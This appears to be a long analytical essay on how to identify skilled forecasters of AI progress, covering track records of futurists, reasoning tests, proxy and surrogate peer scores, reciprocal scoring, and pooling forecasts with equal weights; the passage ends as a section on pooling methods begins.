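Many predictions from the last century have passed their deadlines, but Muehlhauser found very few lessons in old forecasts that covered ten years or more. Many were too vague to score, and for others the necessary data were missing. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and they often had little reason to care about accuracy because nobody planned to check. It is hard to tell an impressive success from an obvious one without a simple method's forecasts for comparison. Few studies could show why one method did better than another, and the old questions may not resemble the ones a funder faces now.

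Muehlhauser commissioned a study, Mullins (2018), that collected long-range forecasts from old documents and checked them. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what counted as reliable. A more precise forecast, from 1967, was also hard to check. It predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000, but the researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older, so they had to guess. Muehlhauser found the results difficult to learn from. Such collections are even less useful for choosing forecasters, because different forecasters rarely answered the same questions.

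*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, contains 100 technology forecasts. Eight judges later rated about 45% of them as accurate. According to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Kahn and Wiener apparently expected 90–95% of the forecasts to come true, although the wording leaves some doubt. If they had given each forecast a 92% chance, their Brier score would be about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. This is a good reason to distrust very confident long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show whom to ask instead, because we have no rival forecasts of the same 100 innovations.

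Arb, the consultancy that reviewed the evidence on superforecasters and experts, also scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, who describes the work in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and rated how surprising each would have seemed at the time. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, leaving out ambiguous ones:

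| | All predictions | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 correct (44%) | 10 of 21 correct (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 correct (47%) | 14 of 24 correct (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 correct (32%) | 1 of 17 correct (6%) |

Heinlein's record on difficult predictions is so much worse than Asimov's or Clarke's that luck alone probably doesn't explain it. People probably do differ in how well they foresee technology decades ahead. But each writer chose what to predict, and Arb's scorers judged difficulty when they could already know what had happened. Karnofsky found many of Clarke's successes less impressive than Asimov's, despite the similar percentages. More importantly, the exercise has no short-range scores for the three men, so we can't use it to learn whether anyone could have known in 1964 to trust Asimov over Heinlein.

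Letting people choose their own questions can hide a drop in accuracy over longer horizons. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analyzed 743 scored forecasts by Open Philanthropy staff about the results of grants and found that the longer-range ones were about as accurate as the others. Prieto suggests this is because staff avoided distant questions that looked especially hard. Also, only 13% of the organization's forecasts had horizons of four years or more.

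Luu graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that all of them had poor records. For contrast, Luu added people with better records, and noticed that they tended to know their subject deeply and learn from their errors. That agrees with the nuclear results, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because Luu picked the successful predictors from memory and may not have remembered equally knowledgeable people whose predictions failed.

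The inventor Ray Kurzweil is one of the few forecasters whose predictions have been scored at two long horizons. Karnofsky reports that of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those for 2019, almost three times as many were false as true, though they may also have been bolder. Such scores depend heavily on the grader. Luu rated one list of Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, while others had claimed 86%.

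Still, we would expect a decline like this from someone who overestimates growth rates, as Luu thinks Kurzweil does. A forecaster who expects computing power to double every 12 months, when it really takes 15, will overestimate it by about a third after two years but by a factor of 16 after twenty. That forecaster could easily rank near the top on yes/no questions about the next two years.

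## Tests, credentials and habits as signs of skill

Most AI specialists have no scored forecasts, so anyone assembling a panel has to judge them by other signs. Degrees, publications and reputation are the easiest to look up. Reasoning tests take more effort to administer, and forecasting habits can be observed only once people start forecasting.

Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between signs of skill and forecasting accuracy from 16 papers. The median was 0.20, excluding measures of past accuracy. A sign with that correlation accounts for 4% of the variation in accuracy, and the forecaster who looks better on it will be the more accurate of two only about 56% of the time.

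These are the ranges for the main signs, with positive numbers meaning better accuracy:

| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning tests (numeracy, number series, visual patterns, trick questions) | 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Tests of political knowledge | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Self-reported open-mindedness | 0 to 0.15 |
| Education | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Research impact (h-index) | 0 to 0.15 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0 to 0.09 |
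| Updating forecasts often | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Updating in small steps | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| Citing comparison classes in written explanations | 0.18 to 0.32 |

The studies used different questions, forecasters and scoring methods, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But credentials were clearly poor predictors of accuracy. The h-index, which combines how much a researcher has published with how often that work is cited, was unrelated to accuracy in a study of clinical trial forecasts. An advanced degree made no difference in the Good Judgment Project, but volunteers needed a bachelor's degree to take part, so the comparison excluded people with less education.

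Fame may even be a bad sign. In Tetlock's study of political experts, those who were consulted more often by governments, businesses and the media tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33.

People's descriptions of their own thinking are not much better signs of skill. Tetlock had earlier found that experts who drew on many perspectives ("foxes") were better calibrated than those with one big idea ("hedgehogs"). But in the Good Judgment Project, scores on a questionnaire meant to tell the two apart did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that once such a measure becomes well known, people learn which answers make them look good.

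### Habits

Forecasters who update often and in small steps tend to be more accurate, even on questions other than those used to measure the habit. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 variables with the scores of 9,694 Good Judgment Project forecasters on 498 questions. Most personality traits and thinking styles were related to accuracy very weakly or not at all. The size of updates was an exception, with coefficients of 0.24 to 0.28. The researchers analyzed scores question by question, where luck is greatest, so we expect their coefficients to be lower than the figures in the table.

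Large updates are probably more a symptom of poor forecasts than a cause. As Schuler and colleagues point out, someone whose first forecast was badly wrong has further to move when news arrives. Update size can still help in choosing forecasters, but on a question about 2045, a bad first forecast may go uncorrected for years.

Small updates can also be a mistake when the news is big. A rule that favored small updates would count against Ajeya Cotra for sharply raising her time-horizon forecast after one METR result, even if she was right to change her mind.

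An organizer could look for signs of accuracy in the written explanations of long-range AI forecasts as soon as they arrive. In shorter-range tournaments, forecasters who mentioned comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past cases, tended to be more accurate. So did those who wrote more, while those who used more language about the future tended to be less accurate. These correlations may not hold for long-range questions, and forecasters who knew about them could add a comparison class without thinking any harder.

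Coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, is harder to fake. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 30% chance by 2040 has made a mistake, whatever happens. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that its scores correlate with accuracy at 0.50 for an 18-item version and 0.39 for a 9-item one. These correlations are high for such a short test, but they come from a study with only 11 forecasting questions. Coherence is also only a minimum standard, since a forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong.

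### How quickly a record becomes more useful

In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Himmelstein and colleagues tracked how well forecasters' traits and past performance predicted their accuracy on later questions. Traits were useful at the start, but past performance was the better predictor once about 20 questions had resolved.

The paid workers in the second season answered about one question in seven, so each had answered only about three of the 20 resolved questions. With the *k* of 23 estimated earlier for these workers, three answers give a reliability of about 0.12, so they explain about 12% of the differences in true skill. Test results and background details explained about 11% of the differences between forecasters. Past performance overtook them this quickly because they were weak predictors, even though three answers reveal little about skill.

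Until about 40 questions had resolved in the first season, the best predictor of a volunteer's later accuracy was effort, measured by how many forecasts they had made, rather than how accurate those forecasts had been.

Tests add little once forecasters have a longer track record. Atanasov and Himmelstein built a statistical model to predict forecasters' accuracy in the Good Judgment Project from their past scores, habits, test results and credentials. Reasoning tests, political knowledge and education didn't improve the model's predictions enough to be worth including, but the size of people's forecast updates did.

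Tests should stay useful for longer on AI questions, because the same chance events affect many of those questions at once. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, a score on the XPT's resolved questions has a reliability of only 0.16, hardly better than the 11% to 14% that traits and background explained in the two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. An organizer with only a few years of AI results would therefore do well to use both tests and past scores.

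### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues have tried to replace months of tournament forecasting with a one-hour test. In their preprint, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, first posted in 2024, they report that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of events, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87.

The test combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Some tasks measure how well people use base rates and how well they revise a probability when they get new evidence. These abilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

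One example question in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, asks how much US food prices would rise over the 12 months to May 2024. People answer with quantiles. The researchers divide each error by the series' past standard deviation so that they can compare errors in dollars with errors in percentages. The full result is available only after such questions resolve, which takes weeks.

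The reasoning tasks alone predict forecasting skill less well. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,194 people a set of such tasks and 36 forecasting questions. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.67, so the tasks explained about 45% of the variance in forecasting scores. Much of the gap between 45% and 75% presumably comes from the forecasting questions, which amount to a very short track record.

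Even 0.67 is far above the 0.09 to 0.34 in the table. Combining many tests raises the correlation, as does giving everyone the same forecasting questions. The participants were probably also more varied than tournament volunteers. An earlier study by Merkle and colleagues found a similar correlation with participants from Facebook. A broad sample is likely to include people who pay little attention, and they would do badly on both the tests and the forecasts. That would raise the correlation without helping anyone choose between two conscientious experts.

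Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the Forecasting Proficiency Test scored above the 75th percentile, so an organizer who accepted only the top quarter of test-takers would turn away a third of the superforecasters. According to the preprint, the top 20% of test-takers also forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. It seems likely that the best forecasters have little chance to stand out on short-range questions about things like food prices, though a less likely explanation is that one person in five really is that good.

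### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing saves time by choosing each test based on the person's results so far, because a task that is much too easy or too hard for someone is a poor measure of their skill. Merkle and colleagues start everyone on the test that is most informative about an average person. They then estimate the person's skill, pick the remaining test that is most informative at that level (or most informative per minute), and repeat. When they applied this procedure to results they had already collected from 146 people, it started with a task on denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance because nine is the bigger number. That task alone correlated at more than 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The order of the tests was much the same for everyone, so a fixed short list works nearly as well. In the Facebook sample, a 17-minute selection correlated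 at 0.61 with accuracy, compared with 0.70 for the full 103 minutes.

Most of the tests are more informative about weak forecasters than strong ones. The scoring method also caps scores at the highest one in the original sample, which hides differences among the top scorers.

Reasoning tests predict accuracy less well among people who all score highly. This is a serious drawback for a panel of AI experts, most of whom would probably do well on the tests. If test scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy among the general public, the correlation would fall to about 0.35 among people in the top 10% on the tests. The tests are therefore better for screening applicants from a large open call than for ranking professors.

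### Does technical knowledge matter more for AI?

The tournament evidence suggests that knowing the subject helps forecasters only slightly, but the tournament questions gave them little opportunity to use such knowledge. Merkle and colleagues chose questions that laypeople could understand. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition's questions covered such varied subjects that few people could have known most of them well.

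The knowledge tests were also poor. In the second season of that competition, the 15-question political quiz had an internal consistency of zero, meaning that people who did well on some questions were no more likely to do well on the others. The quiz barely measured knowledge, so we can't conclude much about its value from the results.

Forecasting a benchmark score may depend more on expertise, such as knowing which training methods are about to spread or whether a test contains faulty questions. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the XPT's AI benchmarks, but this may have been because they were more optimistic about technology. A better check would be to give forecasters a technical quiz about AI before they forecast a varied set of AI questions, including some where progress might disappoint. If knowledge helps, forecasters with high quiz scores should also do better on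 the questions where progress disappoints.

For a public tournament on existential risks, with questions lasting up to a century, Atanasov and Himmelstein expect reasoning tests to be moderately useful, as well as knowledge tests that also ask people how confident they are in their answers. They expect other signs of expertise to add little. This is an informed guess, since they acknowledge there is little evidence on forecasting skill outside politics and economics.

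### Career and financial stakes

Many of the people who know the most about AI would benefit if it developed in a particular way. An employee with shares in an AI company may want fast progress, while an academic who has spent years dismissing the technology may want it to stall.

The closest evidence comes from a study, described by Atanasov and Himmelstein, in which physicians predicted whether treatments in clinical trials would work. Those who had worked on a trial were slightly less accurate about it than independent observers, but the correlation was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. A stake may still bias forecasts, because the physicians on a trial presumably knew more about it, and that knowledge may have made up for wishful thinking. An organizer who excluded everyone with a stake would lose their knowledge as well as their bias.

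Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for AI. LEAP could run it as its questions resolve, because its panel includes both people from the AI industry and academic computer scientists. Comparing their errors on company revenue would be especially useful, since employees have the most to gain there and also the best information.

### Who agrees to join

Forecasting panels attract unusual people. Kokotajlo reports that 83% of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were men, 74% were US citizens and 57% had postgraduate training. Many people who sign up never forecast. In the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 1,939 people completed the tests for Himmelstein and colleagues, but only 559 made any forecasts and 326 made at least five. Those who forecast were close in age and gender to those who didn't, but this comparison omits the most important difference, how interested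 they were.

Payment changes who takes part, and a sign of skill that works in one group may fail in another. Education predicted accuracy among the first season's volunteers but not among the second season's paid workers, perhaps because only 11% of the workers had a bachelor's degree. On the political quiz, the volunteers were overconfident by an average of 2 percentage points and the paid workers by 15, though the exact gap is doubtful because the second quiz was shorter and less reliable.

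For AI panels, the bigger worry is that people who expect AI to transform the world are more willing to spend hours forecasting it. Reweighting can correct for this only if the organizers have recorded the right characteristic. LEAP's researchers could adjust for ties to effective altruism but not for enthusiasm, which they didn't measure. An easy check would be to ask everyone who declines an invitation for a single forecast, such as the year they expect AGI, and compare their answers with the panel's.

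## Scoring forecasters against their peers when outcomes are missing

An organizer who can't wait until 2040 for outcomes can score each forecast by comparing it with other people's forecasts on the same question. Researchers call these scores intersubjective. They are available as soon as a few people have answered, and in the Good Judgment Project's data one of them predicted accuracy better than any other measure that doesn't need outcomes. However, they won't reveal an error that all the forecasters share.

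### Distance from the crowd

The simplest peer-based score is the proxy score, which puts the pooled forecast in the place of the outcome. If *p* is the forecaster's probability and *c* is the pooled one,

Proxy score = (*p* − *c*)²

Lower is better, as with the Brier score. Forecasters don't have to answer any extra questions.

The method assumes that the pool is unbiased, so that its errors average out to zero. Suppose the true chance is *q*, and the pool's error is unrelated to the forecaster's. The expected proxy score is then

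(*p* − *q*)² + variance of the pool's error

The second term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so whoever is closest to the true chance gets the best expected score. But if the pool is too high by *b* on average, the first term becomes (*p* − *q* − *b*)², and people who share the bias get the best expected score.

The expected Brier score is a close relative. It is the average of the Brier scores a forecaster could get, weighted by the probability the crowd gives to each outcome. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, give the example of someone who sees a 15% chance of finishing a dissertation before the end of 2022, when a crowd of experts says 25%. On the 0 to 1 scale, the forecaster's Brier score will be 0.7225 if the dissertation is done in time and 0.0225 if it isn't, so the expected score is

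0.25 × 0.7225 + 0.75 × 0.0225 = 0.1975

For any yes/no question, this equals (*p* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*), which is the proxy score plus a term that depends only on the crowd. The two scores therefore rank people identically if everyone answers the same questions. Both need the same assumption. The rankings can differ when people choose their questions, because the extra term penalizes anyone who picks questions on which the crowd is unsure. The proxy score is usually fairer in that case.

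### A noisy stand-in for the outcome

Surrogate scores allow for a crowd that makes mistakes, even lopsided ones. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start with a stand-in for the outcome that is sometimes wrong. Let *e*₁ be the chance that the stand-in is no when the true outcome is yes, and *e*₀ the chance that it is yes when the true outcome is no. If the forecaster's Brier score would be *Y* for a yes and *N* for a no, the surrogate score is

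((1 − *e*₀)*Y* − *e*₁*N*) / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if the stand-in is yes

((1 − *e*₁)*N* − *e*₀*Y*) / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀) if the stand-in is no

For a forecast of 80%, *Y* is 0.04 and *N* is 0.64. If the error rates are 30% for *e*₁ and 10% for *e*₀, the surrogate score is −0.26 when the stand-in is yes and 0.74 when it is no. Surrogate scores can be negative, unlike true Brier scores, but their average is correct. If the event happens, the stand-in is yes 70% of the time, and the average is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04, which is the true Brier score. Surrogate scores are noisier than true Brier scores, so the method needs many questions.

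When only forecasts are available, Liu and Chen make the stand-in for the missing outcome from another forecaster's answer. If a randomly chosen peer said 70%, the stand-in has a 70% chance of being yes. They estimate the stand-in's two error rates from how often the stand-ins made from one, two and three randomly chosen peers are all yes on the same question. Those three frequencies are enough to solve for both error rates if someone knows whether more or fewer than half of the events will happen. Without that knowledge, the same frequencies could come from a crowd that is usually right or one that is usually wrong.

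The calculation assumes that error rates are the same across questions and that, for a given outcome, one peer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If everyone copied the same flawed article, they would always agree, and the equations would give an error rate of zero.

Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of questions with known answers, such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. In one set of art questions, people were wrong 67% of the time on one kind of item, and the method estimated 59% without seeing the correct answers. A plain proxy score couldn't have detected that the crowd was mostly wrong. The method did worse on skin lesions, where the true error rates were 29% and 43% and it estimated 13% and 29%. None of its estimates for the seven sets was too high, and most were too low, as we would expect if people shared some of their mistakes.

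The correction seems to matter little in practice. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that surrogate scores did slightly better than proxy scores across 14 datasets. But in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used five peer-based scores, including these two, to choose forecasters for a pool. They found no significant difference in how much each score improved the pool. I'd start with the proxy score because it is much easier to explain to a panel.

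### How well proxy scores find good forecasters

In an early test that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, Witkowski and colleagues compared pairs of forecasters. They calculated proxy scores on 30 questions and checked accuracy on different ones. The forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Himmelstein and colleagues paid people recruited online to forecast 11 events in politics, economics and the COVID-19 pandemic, five times each at intervals of about three weeks. For the 175 people who stayed to the end, expected Brier scores correlated at 0.66 with actual Brier scores on the same questions. That correlation is inflated because the same forecasts produced both scores. When the researchers split the questions into a group of five and a group of six, in all 462 possible ways, expected Brier scores on one group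 correlated at an average of 0.44 with accuracy on the other. The two studies agree well, since a correlation of about 0.45 would make the better-scoring of two forecasters the more accurate one 65% of the time.

The Good Judgment Project's data give higher figures. Proxy scores on one random half of a forecaster's questions correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on the other half, or 0.52 when Atanasov and Himmelstein used only the first forecast on each question. The lower figure is the better guide for long-range questions, because forecasters won't have had years of news to help them correct a poor first forecast.

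Proxy scores are also more repeatable than accuracy scores. For first forecasts, the correlation between halves was 0.77 for proxy scores and 0.68 for Brier scores. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* suggests this is because chance in the outcomes adds error to accuracy scores. Proxy scores don't use outcomes, so a lucky guess can't improve them.

Proxy scores can be repeatable without predicting accuracy well. By the reliability formula from earlier, with the project's *k* of 7, first-forecast proxy scores on about 21 unresolved questions predict accuracy only as well as scores on about four resolved ones. Even an unlimited number of unresolved questions would predict it only as well as about six resolved ones, because proxy scores measure closeness to the crowd rather than accuracy.

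Resolved questions about AI also carry little information. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the XPT's 38 resolved questions are only as informative as about 4.5 independent ones. Proxy scores could therefore be about as informative as all 38, provided the crowd is as unbiased about AI as the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were about geopolitics.

### Using both kinds of score

An organizer can use the outcomes that are already known without waiting for the rest. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) is about finding good forecasters sooner. One way to do that is to combine real scores on resolved questions with proxy scores on the others.

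Atanasov and Himmelstein's results suggest that combining proxy scores with past accuracy would help. Their model predicted forecasters' accuracy on one half of the questions when the other half had already resolved. Proxy scores on the unresolved half still improved the predictions, and had larger coefficients than past accuracy. Confidence also improved the predictions. Among people equally close to the crowd, those whose first forecasts were further from 50% tended to be more accurate, though that may only mean that the pooled forecast was too cautious.

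Proxy scores save more time when questions take longer to resolve. The median Good Judgment Project question stayed open for less than three months, so if 21 such questions launched together, the first four would probably resolve within that time, and proxy scores would save weeks. For questions due in 2040, they could save more than a decade. But researchers have tested proxy scores only on questions that resolved quickly, and nobody knows whether a crowd is as unbiased 14 years ahead as it is over shorter periods.

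Himmelstein and colleagues found that proxy scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than at distinguishing strong ones from each other. A single forecaster picked for a good expected Brier score did about as well as the averaged forecasts of a much larger random group, mainly because selection removed people prone to large errors. The same person ranked first in every round, so the result could have been a fluke, but picking someone at random from the top 50 also worked. Selection didn't make large crowds more accurate.

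### Predicting another group's forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, people are explicitly asked to predict what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They would divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and pay each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. They designed it mainly as an incentive for questions that will never resolve, or will resolve too late to pay anyone for accuracy.

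Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another group's forecasts works only if they expect that group to be skilled, honest and hardworking. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. Each outcome is stable, since anyone who deviates loses the prize. If everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modeling, only the 500 million estimate is stable.

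Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using private information. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language would score better by ignoring it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team is unlikely to miss the article. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That reply is reasonable for a published article, but it doesn't help with an AI company's employee who has seen an unreleased model and can't talk about it. Reciprocal scoring would reward that employee for forecasting as if the model didn't exist.

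The first of their two studies was a randomized experiment. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win $100 for accuracy. Another could win $100 for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw for the same prizes. These are the median errors, in standard deviations relative to the control group's mean, so more negative is better:

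| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both incentives clearly improved on the random draw. Reciprocal scoring did as well as paying for accuracy on the middle estimate. It did slightly worse on the full set of percentiles, and that difference was statistically significant.

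*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that this experiment was closer to a test of proxy scoring. Participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who had every reason to be honest because they were competing for accuracy against real outcomes. Two groups paid only to predict each other might behave differently, and skilled forecasters might be better at colluding. I think that's right. The experiment also tested whether the incentive makes people try harder, not whether those who score well on it are the best forecasters.

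In the second study, both groups predicted each other's forecasts. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the totals. The teams couldn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. The incentives seem to have worked fairly well, and the forecasters seem to have been fairly honest. Of the 19 people who answered an anonymous survey afterward, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by an average of about 15%.

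But the forecasts the teams agreed on were too low. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual total was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Peer scoring would have given a forecaster who foresaw those totals a lower score than one who shared the teams' error.

### When the whole crowd is wrong

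Suppose the crowd gives an event a 10% chance. Nina agrees, and Omar says 40%.

| | Forecast | Proxy score | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 10% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Omar | 40% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Nina has a perfect proxy score and Omar looks careless. If the event then happens, Omar turns out to have made the better forecast.

One such event doesn't prove that the proxy score ranked the wrong person first, because that depends on the event's true chance. The ranking is correct if that chance was below 25%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, because Nina's expected Brier score is then better, and wrong if it was above 25%.

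On mixed questions about world events, the crowd will be too high on some and too low on others, so people like Omar will be scored fairly on average. The outcomes of questions about AI share a common cause, so the crowd's errors can all be in the same direction. If the crowd is 15 points too low on every question and Omar is exactly right each time, his average proxy score is 0.0225. Nina's forecasts are scattered about 10 points around the crowd's, so her average is 0.01. Her lower score will rank her above Omar however many questions they answer. Surrogate scores may not fix this, since they depend on peers making their mistakes independently.

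Forecasters are quite likely to share such an error about AI, because they have done so before. An XPT superforecaster who gave AI a 30% chance of winning Olympiad gold as early as it did would have had a terrible proxy score, because their colleagues had nearly ruled it out. The next shared error could be in the other direction. Forecasters have raised their expectations a great deal since 2022, and if progress slows, the people whom proxy scores now penalize for being too cautious will turn out to have been right.

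A forecaster's score also depends on who is in the crowd. Someone who expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028 matches LEAP's median superforecaster but is two years off its median expert. An organizer who picks the reference crowd therefore largely decides who will look skilled, which is a problem if the scores are meant to help choose between superforecasters and experts.

Atanasov and Himmelstein expect peer-based scores to be the most useful sign of skill in a public tournament on existential risk, where few questions resolve early. But they accept that these scores may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views. I'd give that risk more weight than they do for AI questions, because a panel that drops everyone far from the consensus loses the people who would have warned it of a shared mistake.

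Two changes would make the scores safer. The first is to score old forecasts against newer pooled ones. If the crowd moves from 10% to 30% over two years, Nina's original forecast gets a proxy score of 0.04 and Omar's gets 0.01, so Omar receives some credit long before the question resolves. LEAP could do this because it repeats some of its questions. But the newer consensus may also be wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecasts shifted to later dates during 2025 and then to much earlier dates in 2026, so scoring people against those forecasts would have favored different people in different years.

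The other is to calculate proxy scores across several subjects. A forecaster who is far from the crowd on oil prices, elections and AI is probably careless, but one who differs only on AI may know something the others don't, and is worth talking to before anyone cuts their weight.

### Who predicted other people's views best

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended reciprocal scoring for questions about threats to humanity, and the XPT used it later that year. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted other people's. Those who predicted other people's forecasts best gave lower probabilities of human extinction.

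The lower estimates may seem more trustworthy. Predicting what thoughtful people will say requires understanding their arguments, and someone who understands both sides should have better-informed views. Superforecasters were also the group whose views were worth predicting in the COVID-19 experiment.

But the result could easily arise without any difference in skill. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median estimate of some risk is 2%, and everyone guesses that the median is halfway between its actual value and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 0% guesses 1% and misses by one point, while someone at 20% guesses 11% and misses by nine. Estimates can't go below zero, so in this case only people with high estimates can miss by much. They will look like poor judges of other people whether the true risk is 0.1% or 20%. Karger, Rosenberg and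 colleagues did find that the XPT participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

Familiarity may also have contributed. Superforecasters made up more than half of the participants and gave lower estimates of extinction risk than the experts. Many of them had forecast alongside each other for years, so they may have known how their colleagues think.

Results on the XPT's resolved questions favor these more mundane explanations. If predicting others' forecasts well were a sign of general forecasting skill, and that skill led to lower risk estimates, people who were accurate on the resolved questions should also have given lower risk estimates. They didn't, though 38 questions are weak evidence. A better test would be whether people who predicted others' forecasts well on subjects unrelated to extinction, such as the price of hydrogen, also gave lower estimates of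 extinction risk.

### A prediction about opinions, read as a probability

Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misread. LEAP's researchers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The first version of the report wrongly presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

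Those are different claims. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it comes, the expert thinks, 90% of the panel will recognize it, and if it doesn't, 15% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

So this expert should answer 30%, despite believing the chance is 20%. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who answers 23% would believe the chance is only about 11%.

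After readers pointed out the mistake, the researchers changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The answers are still ambiguous, because nobody can now tell how each panelist read the question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and many panelists probably did too, since the researchers themselves had confused the two meanings.

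The researchers had a decent reason for asking about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the panel's votes can be counted and used to score forecasts. The researchers could have kept that advantage by asking for the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, which resolves as yes or no. LEAP's question about AGI similarly depends on a majority of panelists. A separate, unscored question could then ask what each expert personally believes.

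## Combining forecasts with equal weights

The simplest way to combine a panel's answers into a single forecast is to weight everyone equally. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit et al., 2019) reports that more advanced methods have improved only marginally on an equally weighted average, and that researchers haven't agreed on a best method. An organizer who chooses equal weights must still decide what to average, and that decision can change the result a great deal when probabilities are small or dates are far apart.

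### Why pooling helps

Errors in different directions cancel when we average forecasts, while errors that everyone shares remain. Suppose each forecaster is off by a random error with standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two forecasters on the same question have a correlation of *r*. The error of an average of *n* forecasts then has a variance of

*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If *n* forecasters make independent errors, each with a typical size of *s*, the expected squared error of their average is *s*²/*n*. Ten forecasters who are each typically off by 15 percentage points would then have an average that is typically off by less than 5. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average of ten is typically off by 11 points, and adding another 990 people only reduces that to 10.6. Both calculations also assume that each forecaster's errors average out to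 zero. If everyone is 10 points too low, the average will be too, however many people join.

Averaging also comes with a guarantee. For any yes/no question,

average of the forecasters' Brier scores = Brier score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts

so the mean forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. Three people who say 1%, 10% and 50% have an average Brier score of 0.087 if the event doesn't happen and 0.680 if it does. Their mean forecast, 20.3%, scores 0.041 or 0.635, which is better by 0.045 either way. The best of the three will still beat the mean, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

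In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move an average participant ahead of about 84% of the field. The improvement is over five times the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups. But pooling couldn't correct the participants' shared mistake about language models.

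### Four ways to pool

These are the most common equal-weight methods, with their results for forecasts of 1%, 10% and 50%:

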